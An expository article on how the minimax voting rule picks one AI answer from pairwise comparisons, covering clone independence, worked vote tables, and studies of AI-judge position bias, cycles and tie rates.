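# Near-duplicate answers and the minimax voting rule when AI responses are compared in pairs

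## How minimax picks one answer from pairwise comparisons

A language model asked ten times to explain inflation will usually write ten different answers, some better than others, so developers often sample several answers and keep only one. To choose it, many systems show the answers two at a time to people, or to a second AI model, and record which one wins each comparison. A voting rule then uses those results to pick a single answer.

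Minimax, also known as the Simpson–Kramer method, is a rule from election theory, applied here with answers as the candidates. It picks the answer whose worst head-to-head loss is the smallest. Its choice can change when someone adds near-identical versions of an answer already being compared, a weakness that voting theorists documented in the 1980s.

### From one prompt to a table of votes

A system samples N answers to one prompt and pairs each answer with every other. For each pair, human raters or an AI judge (a model that compares two answers) vote for the better answer. The system records the vote totals in a table with one row and one column per answer, then applies the voting rule to the table to pick one answer.

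AI judges appear to be better at comparing answers in pairs than at grading each one separately, although comparing is slower. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 500 pairs, and the judge was 86% accurate when it compared the two answers and 59% accurate when it scored each one alone. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation, which is that a comparison requires only a relative preference, whereas separate grades must all be on the same scale.

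Comparing every pair of answers takes many comparisons. Each of N answers meets N − 1 others, and counting each meeting once gives N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. With nine raters voting on every pair, the totals rise to 405 and 44,550 votes. Some developers therefore skip pairs. The system that Zhou and colleagues built starts from 20 answers, and in most rounds it compares each with only four randomly chosen others, which takes 40 comparisons instead of the 190 in a full round robin. Minimax is poorly suited to skipping pairs because it scores each answer by a single entry in the table, and that entry may belong to a skipped pair.

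Wu and colleagues ran full round robins for a 2026 translation competition. Their system produced eight successive versions of each translation and had an AI judge compare every pair twice, for 56 judgments per translation. It swapped the order the second time because judges tend to favor an answer for its position in the prompt. The team then picked the version with the best balance of wins and losses. Minimax starts from the same kind of pairwise results but also uses the size of each loss.

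### The rule

Let v(y, x) stand for the number of votes that prefer answer y to answer x. If v(y, x) is greater than v(x, y), then y defeats x, and the strength of that defeat is v(y, x), the number of votes on the winning side. Otherwise the strength is zero. The score of an answer is the strength of its worst defeat:

score(x) = the largest v(y, x) among all answers y that defeat x, or 0 if none does

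The answer with the smallest score wins. The rule is called minimax because it minimizes a maximum. If two answers share the smallest score, the rule returns a tie, which has to be broken some other way, such as by a coin toss.

Theorists call this version minimax with "winning votes" because it measures a defeat only by the winner's votes. Another version uses the margin, which is the winner's votes minus the loser's, so a 6–3 defeat has strength 3 instead of 6. In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) define both versions and note that margins are now the usual choice. The two versions always agree when every rater votes on every pair and has to pick a side, because they then put the defeats in the same order. With n raters, a defeat by a margin of m has (n + m)/2 votes on the winning side, so a larger margin always means more winning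 votes. The versions can disagree if raters may declare ties or some pairs receive more votes than others.

Simpson published the rule in 1969 and Kramer, independently, in 1977. Darlington (2018) expected a different rule to do best, but then designed five very different computer simulations of how well voting systems pick the best candidate, and minimax won all five by wide margins. These were simulated elections, and AI answers may behave differently. Researchers have begun to use the rule in AI evaluation. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes the margins version among its methods for ranking 20 models, with each benchmark question treated as a voter. However, it ranks whole models, whose number is small and known, rather than answers sampled for one prompt.

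### A clear winner and a cycle

Suppose nine raters compare three answers, A, B and C, and each rater has a consistent ranking. Four raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, two rank them B, C, A, one ranks them B, A, C, and two rank them C, A, B. Each cell in the table below gives the number of votes for the row's answer over the column's answer, so the votes against an answer are in its column.

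| Votes for row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | – | 7 |
| C | 4 | 2 | – |
| **Worst defeat of the column's answer** | **0** | **6** | **7** |

A beats B by 6 to 3 and C by 5 to 4. The four votes for C over A do not count against A because they are not a majority. B loses only to A, with six votes against it. C loses to both A and B, and its worst defeat is to B, with seven votes against it. Minimax picks A because A has no defeats.

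An answer that beats every other answer head to head, as A does here, is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French voting theorist. Minimax always picks the Condorcet winner when the pool contains one. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so its score is zero. Every other answer has lost to it, and a defeat needs at least one vote on the winning side, so every other score is above zero. This holds for both winning votes and margins, and A would still win if it had beaten both rivals by a single vote.

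Now suppose the rater who ranked the answers B, A, C decides that C is better than A and changes the ranking to B, C, A. The only vote that changes is this rater's vote between A and C, which moves from A to C.

| Votes for row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 4 |
| B | 3 | – | 7 |
| C | 5 | 2 | – |
| **Worst defeat of the column's answer** | **5** | **6** | **7** |

A still beats B and B still beats C, but C now beats A. This loop of defeats is a majority cycle, and it leaves the pool without a Condorcet winner. Every rater remains perfectly consistent; the loop appears only when their votes are added up. Each answer has one win and one loss, so a count of wins would leave all three level. Minimax separates them by the size of the loss and picks A again, with five votes against it. (By margins the scores are 1, 3 and 5, and A wins there too.)

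A natural defense of that choice is that the minimax winner is the option closest to being a Condorcet winner. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) observes that it would need the fewest additional voters to become one. The paper's statement is about margins, which are equivalent here. Two more raters who put A first would give A a majority over every other option, while B would need four more raters who put it first and C would need six.

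The frequency of cycles matters because minimax always picks the Condorcet winner when a pool has one. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) examined 3,600 sets of AI-judge results, each covering seven AI systems and five questions. Some sets contained majority cycles, which shows that cycles occur in practice. However, the finding does not carry over directly to answers for one prompt, because the comparisons were between systems and, with only five questions per set, a single verdict could easily tip a majority.

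*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with three or more raters whose preferences are independent, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner approaches one as the number of answers grows. Real raters share many standards, however, and a plainly wrong answer will lose to most of the others whoever is voting. The proof is therefore a better guide to large pools of answers that are close in quality than to pools in general.

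### Clones, and an election for class treasurer

The worry about duplicates is older than language models. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, the economist Nicolaus Tideman (1987) traces it to a school election he ran in at the age of 12. He was running against a girl named Michelle for class treasurer and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

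Tideman defined a clone set as a group of two or more candidates, but not the whole field, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members or level with any of them. Voters may still have strong views about which member is best. If a rater ranks AI answers consistently, each outsider either beats every member of the clone set or loses to every member in that rater's comparisons.

A voting rule has independence of clones if removing one member of a clone set doesn't change whether a member of the set wins or whether any given outsider wins. The removal may change which member wins. Plurality, where each voter names one favorite, failed this test in the treasurer election because the clones split their votes and an outsider gained. Other rules fail because they reward duplication. Tideman's example is the Borda count, which gives a candidate points for every candidate ranked lower,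 so a candidate does better when a slightly inferior copy joins the ballot.

When the candidates are AI answers, near-duplicates can appear without anyone adding them deliberately. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a model's probability is often concentrated on a few kinds of answer, so repeated sampling returns the same underlying answer paraphrased, reordered, lengthened or shortened. The number of versions of each answer in the pool depends largely on accidents of sampling and filtering. *Beyond One Output* (2026) cites two studies of open-ended prompts that found substantial repetition, both among one model's outputs and across different models. Refinement probably adds more near-duplicates. In the translation system of Wu and colleagues, the model wrote each new version by revising the previous one, so the versions are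 likely to be similar.

Such answers are rarely clones in Tideman's strict sense. Software can find and merge identical texts, but as *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out, a model is unlikely to produce exactly the same response twice, so the realistic case is the near-duplicate. Two versions of an answer may differ by one clumsy sentence, and a few raters may prefer a third answer to the clumsier version but not to the other. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how far a pair is from being true clones in two ways: the share of voters who would have to be removed to make the two clones, and the average number of swaps of adjacent candidates per voter needed to put the two side by side in every ranking. The two measures can give very different results. In one of Delemazure's examples, nine voters out of ten place two candidates side by side, while the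 tenth puts them first and last in a field of 100. The share is 0.1, but the average number of swaps is 9.8.

Minimax gives the current pick some protection against new answers. Holliday and Pacuit prove that an option that wins without some rival still wins once the rival joins, provided the option beats the rival head to head and the rival does not win. They measure defeats by margins, but the reasoning also holds for winning votes. A new answer that loses to the current pick doesn't change the pick's worst defeat, and no new answer can make another answer's worst defeat smaller. A new answer can therefore take the win from the current pick only by beating it or by winning outright.

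A reworded copy of a good answer competes on nearly equal terms with the original, and a small improvement in style might be enough for the copy to win. Tideman showed that minimax lacks full independence of clones, at least for rankings in elections. There seem to be no direct tests of minimax on pools of near-duplicate AI answers, so we have to rely on theorems, worked calculations and evidence from related systems to determine whether near-copies of an answer can change which answer minimax picks and, if so, whether the change helps the copied answer or one of its rivals.

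## What exact copies can and cannot change

Exact clones are the simplest case. Suppose a system replaces an answer c in a pool with several versions of it that form a clone set. Each rater then votes between any version and an answer outside the set just as they voted between c and that answer. This is enough to work out which answers can gain or lose from the replacement.

### Copying a loser and copying the winner

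An outsider's results against the other outsiders don't change. It gets the same result against each version of c as it had against c, so a defeat by c now appears several times. Minimax uses only the largest defeat, and repeating a defeat doesn't make it larger, so every outsider keeps its old score.

Each version of c has all of c's old defeats, so it can't score lower than c did. It may score higher, because it can also lose to another version:

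score of a version = c's old score or the version's worst defeat inside the set, whichever is larger

Now suppose c was losing. Then some outsider won with a smaller score than c. Adding copies of c doesn't change that outsider's score, and every version of c scores at least as much as c did. The same outsider therefore wins, however many versions of c the pool contains.

If c was winning, the outsiders' scores can't improve, but the scores of c's versions can get worse. One of those versions still wins as long as at least one scores below the best outsider. If every version scores above that outsider, the outsider wins. It is always the previous runner-up, because the order among the outsiders hasn't changed.

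Under minimax, exact copies can hurt the copied answer but never help it. The Electowiki page *Independence of clone alternatives* distinguishes three ways clones can change a result. In "teaming", cloning a loser makes it win. In "crowding", cloning one loser makes a different loser win. In "vote-splitting", cloning the winner makes it lose. Only vote-splitting can happen under minimax, whereas teaming can happen under the Borda count.

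A manipulator who wanted a particular rival to win would have to copy the leading answer and leave the rival alone. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) studied such cloning as a campaign tactic in *Cloning in Elections*. One rule they consider, Maximin, scores each candidate by the votes it gets in its worst pairing, and it picks the same winners as minimax when every voter ranks the candidates without ties. They observe that a candidate's score changes only if that candidate is cloned, and that cloning can only make it worse. If several answers are ahead of the favored rival, the manipulator therefore has to copy all of them.

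The tactic also fails completely if all the raters rank the versions in the same order, because the top version then loses to none of the others and does exactly as well as the original did.

### Why a single extra copy is harmless

Tideman proved that minimax satisfies independence of clones when clones come in pairs, which he called "identical twins". Two versions of an answer are compared with each other only once, and at most one of them loses. The other has no defeat within the pair, so its score is the same as the original's before the copy was added. The scores of all other answers also stay the same, so one of the two versions wins exactly when the original would have won. The new version may replace the old one as the winner, which independence of clones allows.

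The same argument applies to larger sets of versions if one version loses to none of the others. For example, ten versions of an answer are harmless if most raters agree on which of the ten is best.

Copying can do damage only if every version loses to some other version. In that case, if we move from any version to one that beats it, and keep doing this, we eventually return to a version we have already visited, because the set is finite. The versions therefore contain a majority cycle. A cycle needs at least three members, so copying cannot do damage with fewer than three versions. The defeats must also be large, because the second-placed outsider wins only if every version's worst defeat is stronger than the outsider's own.

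### Tideman's example with three versions

Tideman's Example 4 meets these conditions with 27 voters and four candidates. To apply it to AI answers, suppose a prompt asks what causes inflation. Answers w, x and y all give the explanation that too much money is chasing too few goods, in slightly different words. The fourth answer, z, gives rising production costs as the cause. The 27 raters rank the answers as follows.

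| Raters | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | w, x, y, z |
| 5 | x, y, w, z |
| 4 | y, w, x, z |
| 5 | z, w, x, y |
| 4 | z, x, y, w |
| 3 | z, y, w, x |

Every rater puts z either first or last, so w, x and y form a clone set. If the pool contained just one version of the explanation about money, it would beat z, the explanation about costs, by 15 raters to 12.

With all three versions in the pool, the votes are:

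| Votes for row over column | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | – | 18 | 11 | 15 |
| x | 9 | – | 20 | 15 |
| y | 16 | 7 | – | 15 |
| z | 12 | 12 | 12 | – |
| **Worst defeat of the column's answer** | **16** | **18** | **20** | **15** |

The three versions form a cycle in which w beats x by 18 to 9, x beats y by 20 to 7, and y beats w by 16 to 11. None of them loses to z. Minimax still picks z, because each version loses to another version with at least 16 votes against it, while z's worst defeat has only 15 votes against it.

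This result is odd because z loses to every other answer in the pool. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet loser, and many consider never picking one a basic requirement for a voting rule. Minimax picks z here because it measures every defeat on the same scale, so the raters' 16–11 preference for the wording of y over that of w counts for more than their 15–12 preference for one explanation of inflation over another.

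If any one of the three versions is removed, one of the other two wins instead of z. Without w, answer x beats y by 20 to 7 and z by 15 to 12, so it is undefeated and wins. Without x, y wins, and without y, w wins. Several other voting rules do not pick z in this example.

Adding a fourth version could also reverse the set's loss. If it were a true clone, it would beat z by 15 to 12 like the others, and if a majority of raters also preferred it to each of w, x and y, it would have no defeats. But a clone set never does better than one of its members would do alone.

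### Smaller cases

Electowiki gives a similar example with nine voters instead of 27, in which three clones, B1, B2 and B3, face an outsider, A. Any of the clones alone would beat A by 5 to 4. When all three are present, they beat one another in a cycle, each time by 6 to 3. Each clone then has six votes against it in its worst defeat, while A has five, so A wins.

The smallest possible case appears in *Violation of Independence of Clones*, an example in the documentation of pref-voting, a software library for voting methods. Three raters compare three clones and an outsider. The clones beat one another in a cycle, and each beats the outsider, all by 2 to 1. Every answer's worst defeat is therefore 2 to 1, so minimax returns a four-way tie. Removing one clone makes another clone win outright.

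If each rater ranks the answers consistently, this failure requires at least three raters and four answers. The cycle needs three clones, and the pool needs an outsider. Two raters can't produce a cycle, because every defeat would need both their votes, so both would have to rank the clones in a circle. The three-rater example does less damage than Tideman's, because the outsider only ties for first. If a lottery breaks the tie with equal chances, the outsider's chance of winning rises from zero to one in four.

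### Why this does not contradict the protection against spoilers

Under minimax, the current pick still wins after a new answer is added if the new answer loses to it head-to-head and doesn't win overall. Holliday and Pacuit call this immunity to spoilers. In Tideman's example, z wins despite losing to every other answer, which may look like a counterexample. Whether the property applies there depends on which answer is added last.

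Suppose the pool contains x, y and z, and the pick is x. A new answer, w, is then added and beats x by 18 to 9, so the protection doesn't apply to x. But w can't win either, because it loses to y by 16 to 11, and z becomes the new pick.

Now suppose we start with only the three versions. The rule picks w, because its worst defeat, 16, is the smallest of the three. When z is added, w beats it by 15 to 12, but the rule now picks z. The protection doesn't apply here either, this time because the newcomer itself wins.

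Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, propose a stronger requirement, stability for winners, that would cover the second case. If an answer wins without the newcomer and beats the newcomer head to head, it must still be a winner after the newcomer joins, whether or not the newcomer would otherwise have won. Minimax fails this requirement, which Holliday and Pacuit see as a natural extension of the idea that a Condorcet winner should win.

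The failure can also occur without clones. In pref-voting's *Violation of Stability for Winners*, nine raters start with three answers that beat one another in a cycle, each by 6 to 3, so all three tie. A fourth answer, added later, beats two of them by 6 to 3 and loses to the third by 5 to 4. Five raters oppose the fourth answer in its worst defeat, while six oppose each of the others in theirs, so the fourth answer wins alone even though one of the previous winners beats it. Some raters rank the fourth answer between the original three, so those three aren't a clone set.

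Neither requirement protects x when w arrives, and Holliday and Pacuit have a reason for not requiring more. They describe a three-candidate cycle in which a narrowly beats c, b beats a by more, and c beats b by even more. Without b, a would win. With b present, they think c should win, because a's loss to b is a reason against a even though b does not win the election.

That reasoning is convincing when w is a different kind of answer, but much weaker when w is a rewording of x. Most raters who compare w with z prefer w, so adding w gives no reason to think that z is better than the explanation w and x share. The table of votes doesn't record which answers share an explanation, so minimax treats both cases the same way.

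### How weak a rival can win

In Tideman's example the rival was close behind, with 12 of 27 votes. The consistency of each rater's ranking limits how far behind the rival can be.

Take a cycle of k versions, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on until the last beats the first. A rater with a consistent ranking can't agree with every link in this chain, because that would place the first version above itself. Each rater agrees with at most k − 1 of the k links. With n raters, the links together receive at most n(k − 1) votes, so at least one link has no more than its equal share:

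votes behind the weakest link ≤ n × (k − 1)/k

A rival can win outright only if every version loses to another version by more votes than the rival's worst defeat. Following these defeats from loser to winner leads to a cycle of defeats, each stronger than the rival's worst. A set of k versions gives a cycle of at most k defeats, so the rival's worst defeat must be backed by less than (k − 1)/k of the votes.

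With three versions, the limit is two thirds. A rival whose worst defeat is exactly two thirds can tie at best, and one that has lost by more can't gain anything. This also explains why Electowiki's example has nine voters. The rival has to lose to a majority, and each clone has to lose to another clone by a larger majority, but the clones' defeats can't all exceed two thirds. Nine is the smallest number of voters that meets these conditions, with five votes against the rival and six against each clone.

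The limit becomes weaker as the number of versions grows. For a panel of 27 raters with consistent rankings, it works out as follows.

| Versions of the leading answer | Highest possible strength of the weakest link | Heaviest defeat with which a rival can still win outright |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 votes | 17–10 |
| 4 | 20 votes | 19–8 |
| 5 | 21 votes | 20–7 |
| 10 | 24 votes | 23–4 |
| 27 | 26 votes | 25–2 |

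Elkind and colleagues use rotated rankings to show that raters can reach these figures. With three versions, one group of raters ranks them 1, 2, 3, a second ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2. If the groups are equal in size, each link gets exactly two thirds of the votes. The same pattern works for any number of versions.

If there are n raters and the rival gets s votes in its worst pairing, a manipulator can make it share the win by splitting each answer ahead of it into n/s versions, rounded up, but no fewer. For an outright win, the divisor is s − 1 instead of s. In Tideman's example, there are 27 voters and z has 12 votes, so an outright win takes 27/11 versions, which rounds up to the three he used. A rival can always be made to share the win unless every rater ranks it below the same other answer.

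These figures describe the worst case, which requires a very particular pattern of disagreement. Elkind and colleagues tested how often voters who ordered the clones at random would produce the most extreme version, in which every clone loses to some other clone with at most one voter dissenting. With five voters, this happened once in a million trials for 20 clones and three times in a million for 50. With seven voters, it never happened in a million trials at each size. A rival with more support needs a much less extreme pattern to win, so these trials show only that a very unpopular rival has almost no chance of winning through random disagreement about copies.

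The limit also assumes that each rater is consistent. Raters who vote on one pair at a time may prefer w to x, x to y, and y to w, and so agree with all three links. If a share q of the raters vote in a circle like this, all in the same direction, only the remaining raters have to oppose at least one link each, and the limit rises to 1 − (1 − q)/k of the votes. With 27 raters, of whom nine vote in a circle, the weakest of three links can have 21 votes behind it instead of 18. If everyone votes in a circle, every link can be unanimous. Pairs are safe even when raters are inconsistent, because two versions can't form a cycle.

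### From exact copies to near-copies

Two versions of an AI answer will usually get slightly different votes against other answers. The results for exact copies still hold approximately, and we can calculate the size of the error if every rater must choose a winner in every pair.

An answer's worst votes-against is the largest number of votes that any rival gets against it, whether or not those votes are a majority. According to Electowiki, this measure picks the same winners as winning votes when nobody declares a tie. It is more convenient here because it changes gradually, while a minimax score can jump from 0 to 14 when one of 27 raters switches sides.

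Suppose a is the current pick, b is a losing answer, and someone adds a near-copy of b. Let e be the largest difference between the votes that any outsider gets against b and against the near-copy. Two things can then change:

- The near-copy may take up to e more votes from a than b did, so a's worst votes-against can rise by at most e.
- The outsider that did best against b may do worse against the near-copy, but by no more than e votes. The near-copy's worst votes-against is therefore at least b's figure minus e.

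The near-copy can win outright only if these two changes together exceed the gap between a and b, so the gap must be less than 2e. At a gap of exactly 2e, a tie is possible. A third answer can overtake a only if it was less than e votes behind, because its own figure can't improve. Adding more near-copies doesn't widen these bounds as long as each stays within e votes of b. If e is zero, the copies are exact with respect to the outsiders, and copying a loser changes nothing.

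Someone with a complete table of votes can find e by comparing the two answers' results against each outsider. Delemazure's first measure of near-clones also gives an upper bound on e. If removing a tenth of the raters would make two answers exact clones, an outsider's vote totals against the two answers can differ by at most a tenth of the raters.

A small gap can make a single vote decisive. Delemazure uses a simple set of rankings, shown here with 27 raters. The pool starts with answers a and b, and a wins 14 to 13. Someone then adds b′, a near-copy of b. Thirteen raters rank the answers b′, b, a, and another 13 rank them a, b, b′. These 26 raters all place b and b′ next to each other, but the last rater ranks the answers b′, a, b. The near-copy now beats both other answers 14 to 13 and wins. Here e is 1, and the original gap of 1 is less than 2e.

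This result is hardly a flaw in minimax, since b′ is a Condorcet winner. Delemazure uses the example to prove that under every rule that follows the majority when there are only two options, adding a near-clone will sometimes change the outcome, however close it is to a true clone. A slightly improved copy of an answer that narrowly lost may deserve to win.

Adding one near-copy of the current pick is almost as safe as adding one exact copy, with an exception only in close contests. If the original beats or ties with the near-copy, the original still can't lose to an outsider. If the near-copy beats the original, its results against outsiders are at most e votes worse than the original's were, so an outsider can win outright only if it was less than e votes behind.

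With three or more versions, the versions can again beat one another in a cycle. If the leading answer was at least e votes ahead of every outsider, the small differences between versions can't by themselves make the set lose. An outsider can win outright only if every version also loses heavily enough to another version. The limit of (k − 1)/k still applies when raters rank consistently.

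## How judges and raters vote between near-identical answers

Near-identical answers can distort a minimax result only if they form a loop of strong defeats among themselves. Two answers that differ by a phrase give a judge little to go on, so much depends on what the judge does when it has no real preference. Some AI judges call a tie, while others pick whichever answer comes first, or last, in the prompt. If several judges favor the same position, they can produce a unanimous defeat between two equally good answers.

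### How often an AI judge's choices form a loop

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers from three systems at a time, using prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed a loop on 4% of prompts when the three systems differed clearly in ability and on 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21–23% of prompts in either case, close to the 25% expected from a judge that tossed a coin for each pair. The coin-toss rate is 25% because three pairs have eight possible outcomes and two of them are loops.

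Later judges vary just as much in how often their preferences form loops. On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found loops in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a group with inconsistent preferences, so one loop can add many answers to the count. Yu and colleagues also treated a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. By their definition, A, B and C form an inconsistent group if A beats B and both tie with C, while under minimax this counts as one defeat and no loop.

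Loops become more common as the pool of answers grows. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers per prompt from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had a larger model compare them on 100 prompts. In large enough pools, the judge's choices often formed loops and often left no Condorcet winner. The researchers counted these separately because a Condorcet winner can still exist when a loop involves only weaker answers. Splitting the verdict into separate checklist items reduced both problems but didn't eliminate them.

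A judge can produce a loop without being confused. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that pooling its repeated choices can then create a loop. Repeated calls to such a judge behave like votes from a panel of consistent raters, so the limit of (k − 1)/k on the weakest link in a loop of k answers still applies.

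### What happens when the two answers swap places

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a comparison of near-duplicates. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 AI judges compare all 15 pairs in both orders, with ties allowed. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability, while in the hard version they all came from Gemini-2.5-Flash.

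Each judge gave conflicting verdicts on some pairs, such as a win for one answer in one order and a tie or a loss in the other. Depending on the judge, this happened on 7–28% of pairs in the easy version and 25–57% in the hard version. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent judge on the hard version, with conflicting verdicts on 25% of pairs, compared with 44% for GPT-5-Chat. Six samples from one model aren't necessarily near-duplicates, but order clearly matters more when the answers are more alike.

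In a smaller sample of 50 questions, Feng and colleagues showed the two answers in one order to some people and in the reverse order to others. The human verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. These figures combine the effect of order with ordinary disagreement between people.

The same data suggest that most of the inconsistency comes from the order in which answers are shown, and relatively little from true loops, meaning loops of verdicts that hold in both orders. For each question, Feng and colleagues counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini-2.5-Pro needed 4.08 changes on average in the hard version. It had 3.75 conflicting pairs per question, each of which needs at least one change, leaving 0.33 changes for everything else. A true loop needs at least two more changes, because undoing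 one of its defeats means changing the verdict in both orders. At most about 16% of the questions can therefore have contained one. The same calculation gives a maximum of 8% for GPT-5-Chat and 43% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest of the 13 judges. The actual rates may be much lower.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, separated the effect of order from random variation. They tested four small open models that had to pick a winner. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 31–50% of verdicts on JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges, and 17–38% on the more conversational MT-Bench. On a subset of 100 pairs, repeating the comparison in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47. The judges ran without random sampling, so repeating a comparison in the same order added no information.

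Commercial services are a little less predictable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeated identical comparisons ten times on a cloud platform with the models' randomness setting at zero. Gemini-2.5-Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Across four judges, the rate on one benchmark ranged from 0.13% to almost 10%. Most repeated calls still return the same verdict, so ten calls with the answers in the same order are far from ten independent votes.

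The direction of position bias varies by judge and by task. On a benchmark of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 verdicts by Claude-Haiku-4.5 that showed an effect of order. The judge chose the second position in both orders in 794 of them and the first position in both orders in one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned heavily toward the second position on that benchmark, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three AI judges favored the second answer, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing it more than 60% of the time. People chose it almost exactly half the time.

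In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured position bias of no more than 0.04 in five AI judges. Style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Even with a small average position bias, judges may often reverse their verdicts when the answers swap places, because reversals toward the first answer can cancel out reversals toward the second. The style finding is reassuring for minimax, because a judge that strongly prefers formatting will choose the same answer every time between two copies that differ only in formatting, which ranks the copies without creating a loop.

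### A judge that picks the first of two copies

The order in which answers appear in the prompt can change the winner. Suppose ten different AI judges vote on every pair among three near-identical answers, numbered 1 to 3, and an outsider. Between two copies, each judge picks whichever comes first. Between a copy and the outsider, the judges ignore the order and prefer the copy by 6 to 4. The outsider's worst defeat therefore has six votes against it, so it wins outright under minimax if every copy has at least seven votes against it in some comparison.

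| How the system orders each pair of copies | Votes between copies | Minimax result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower number first | 10–0 for the lower number | Copy 1 wins |
| 1 before 2, 2 before 3, 3 before 1 | 10–0, in a loop | Outsider wins |
| One random order per pair, the same for all judges | 10–0, in a random direction | Outsider wins one time in four |
| A new random order for each judge | Usually close to 5–5 | Outsider wins outright about one time in 100 |
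| Both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as a tie | All ties | A copy wins |

With a fixed order, the copies form a consistent ranking. Copy 1 comes first in both of its comparisons and has no defeats.

The second schedule is the worst choice for this kind of judge because every copy loses 10–0 to another, even though the schedule looks fairer because each copy comes first once and second once. Any single-order schedule has the same problem if each copy comes second against at least one other copy. The usual two-thirds limit for three copies doesn't apply because each judge's votes form a cycle.

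If the system draws one random order for each pair, two of the eight possible results are loops. Drawing a new order for each judge is much safer, because the habit then favors either copy at random and the votes mostly cancel out. A given copy gets at least seven of the ten votes against another about 17% of the time. The outsider wins outright only if this happens in all three pairs of a loop. The loop can run in either direction, so the chance is 2 × 0.17³, or about 1%.

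Replacing the ten judges with ten calls to one judge, with the answers in the same order, can change the result. If that judge always prefers the copies to the outsider, the outsider also loses 10–0, and a loop among the copies produces a four-way tie. The outsider wins outright only if the votes against it are more divided than the votes between copies. This happens when the judges share a position bias but disagree about the outsider.

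Showing every judge each pair in both orders removes the problem in this example. Each judge picks one copy in the first order and the other in the second, so the verdicts conflict and count as a tie. No copy has a defeat, and a tie-break chooses among them. Counting each verdict as a separate vote gives a 10–10 tie, which has the same effect. Using both orders requires twice as many judgments.

Real judges are less extreme, and swapping the answer order helps some more than others. Xu and colleagues compared averaging over both orders with assigning one order at random. Averaging reduced loops by 17–44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some loops remained even on prompts where all of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were the same in both orders, so position was not the only cause.

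A fixed order also has a drawback, because position can affect comparisons between answers that differ. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) compared each pair of answers once, always with the earlier-listed answer first, and ranked the answers by their average result. The order of the list had almost nothing to do with quality, so on prompts with four answers, each place should have won about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the last answer 44.6% of the time, and a Nemotron model picked the first 67.5% of the time. A fixed order may keep copies from forming a loop but still let an answer's place in the list decide which explanation wins.

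### How often judges call a tie

Judges can keep one copy from defeating another by calling a tie, but some rarely do so unless the answers are identical. Gondara and colleagues included 4,000 comparisons of an answer with itself. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, called a tie in 95.8% and 99.6% of these. Nemotron did so in only 42.3% and otherwise tended to prefer the first text.

Tie rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 separately score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. In a smaller pilot with a different judge, where all four answers came from one model, 69% tied.

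Landesberg then compared separate scores with direct comparisons by the same judge on 7,000 pairs. With direct comparisons, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, although the prompt still allowed them. The judge's picks also improved, capturing 61.2% of the gain that perfect choices would have achieved over random ones, up from 21.1%. The sample included 500 pairs with an obviously bad answer, which raised both capture rates.

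When the judge had scored two answers equally but their reference ratings differed, it picked a winner in 97.9% of direct comparisons, and that winner was the better answer 78.5% of the time. Across the whole test, accuracy fell from 94.1% when the answers differed greatly in quality to 66.3% when they differed little. Accuracy could be even lower for near-identical answers, and many verdicts between copies would then be little better than guesses.

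A method that chooses better between two answers won't necessarily choose better from a larger pool. When Landesberg ran full round robins of four answers, separate scoring captured more of the possible gain than direct comparison did: 26.2% versus 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini, and 79.8% versus 68.6% with GPT-5. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts.

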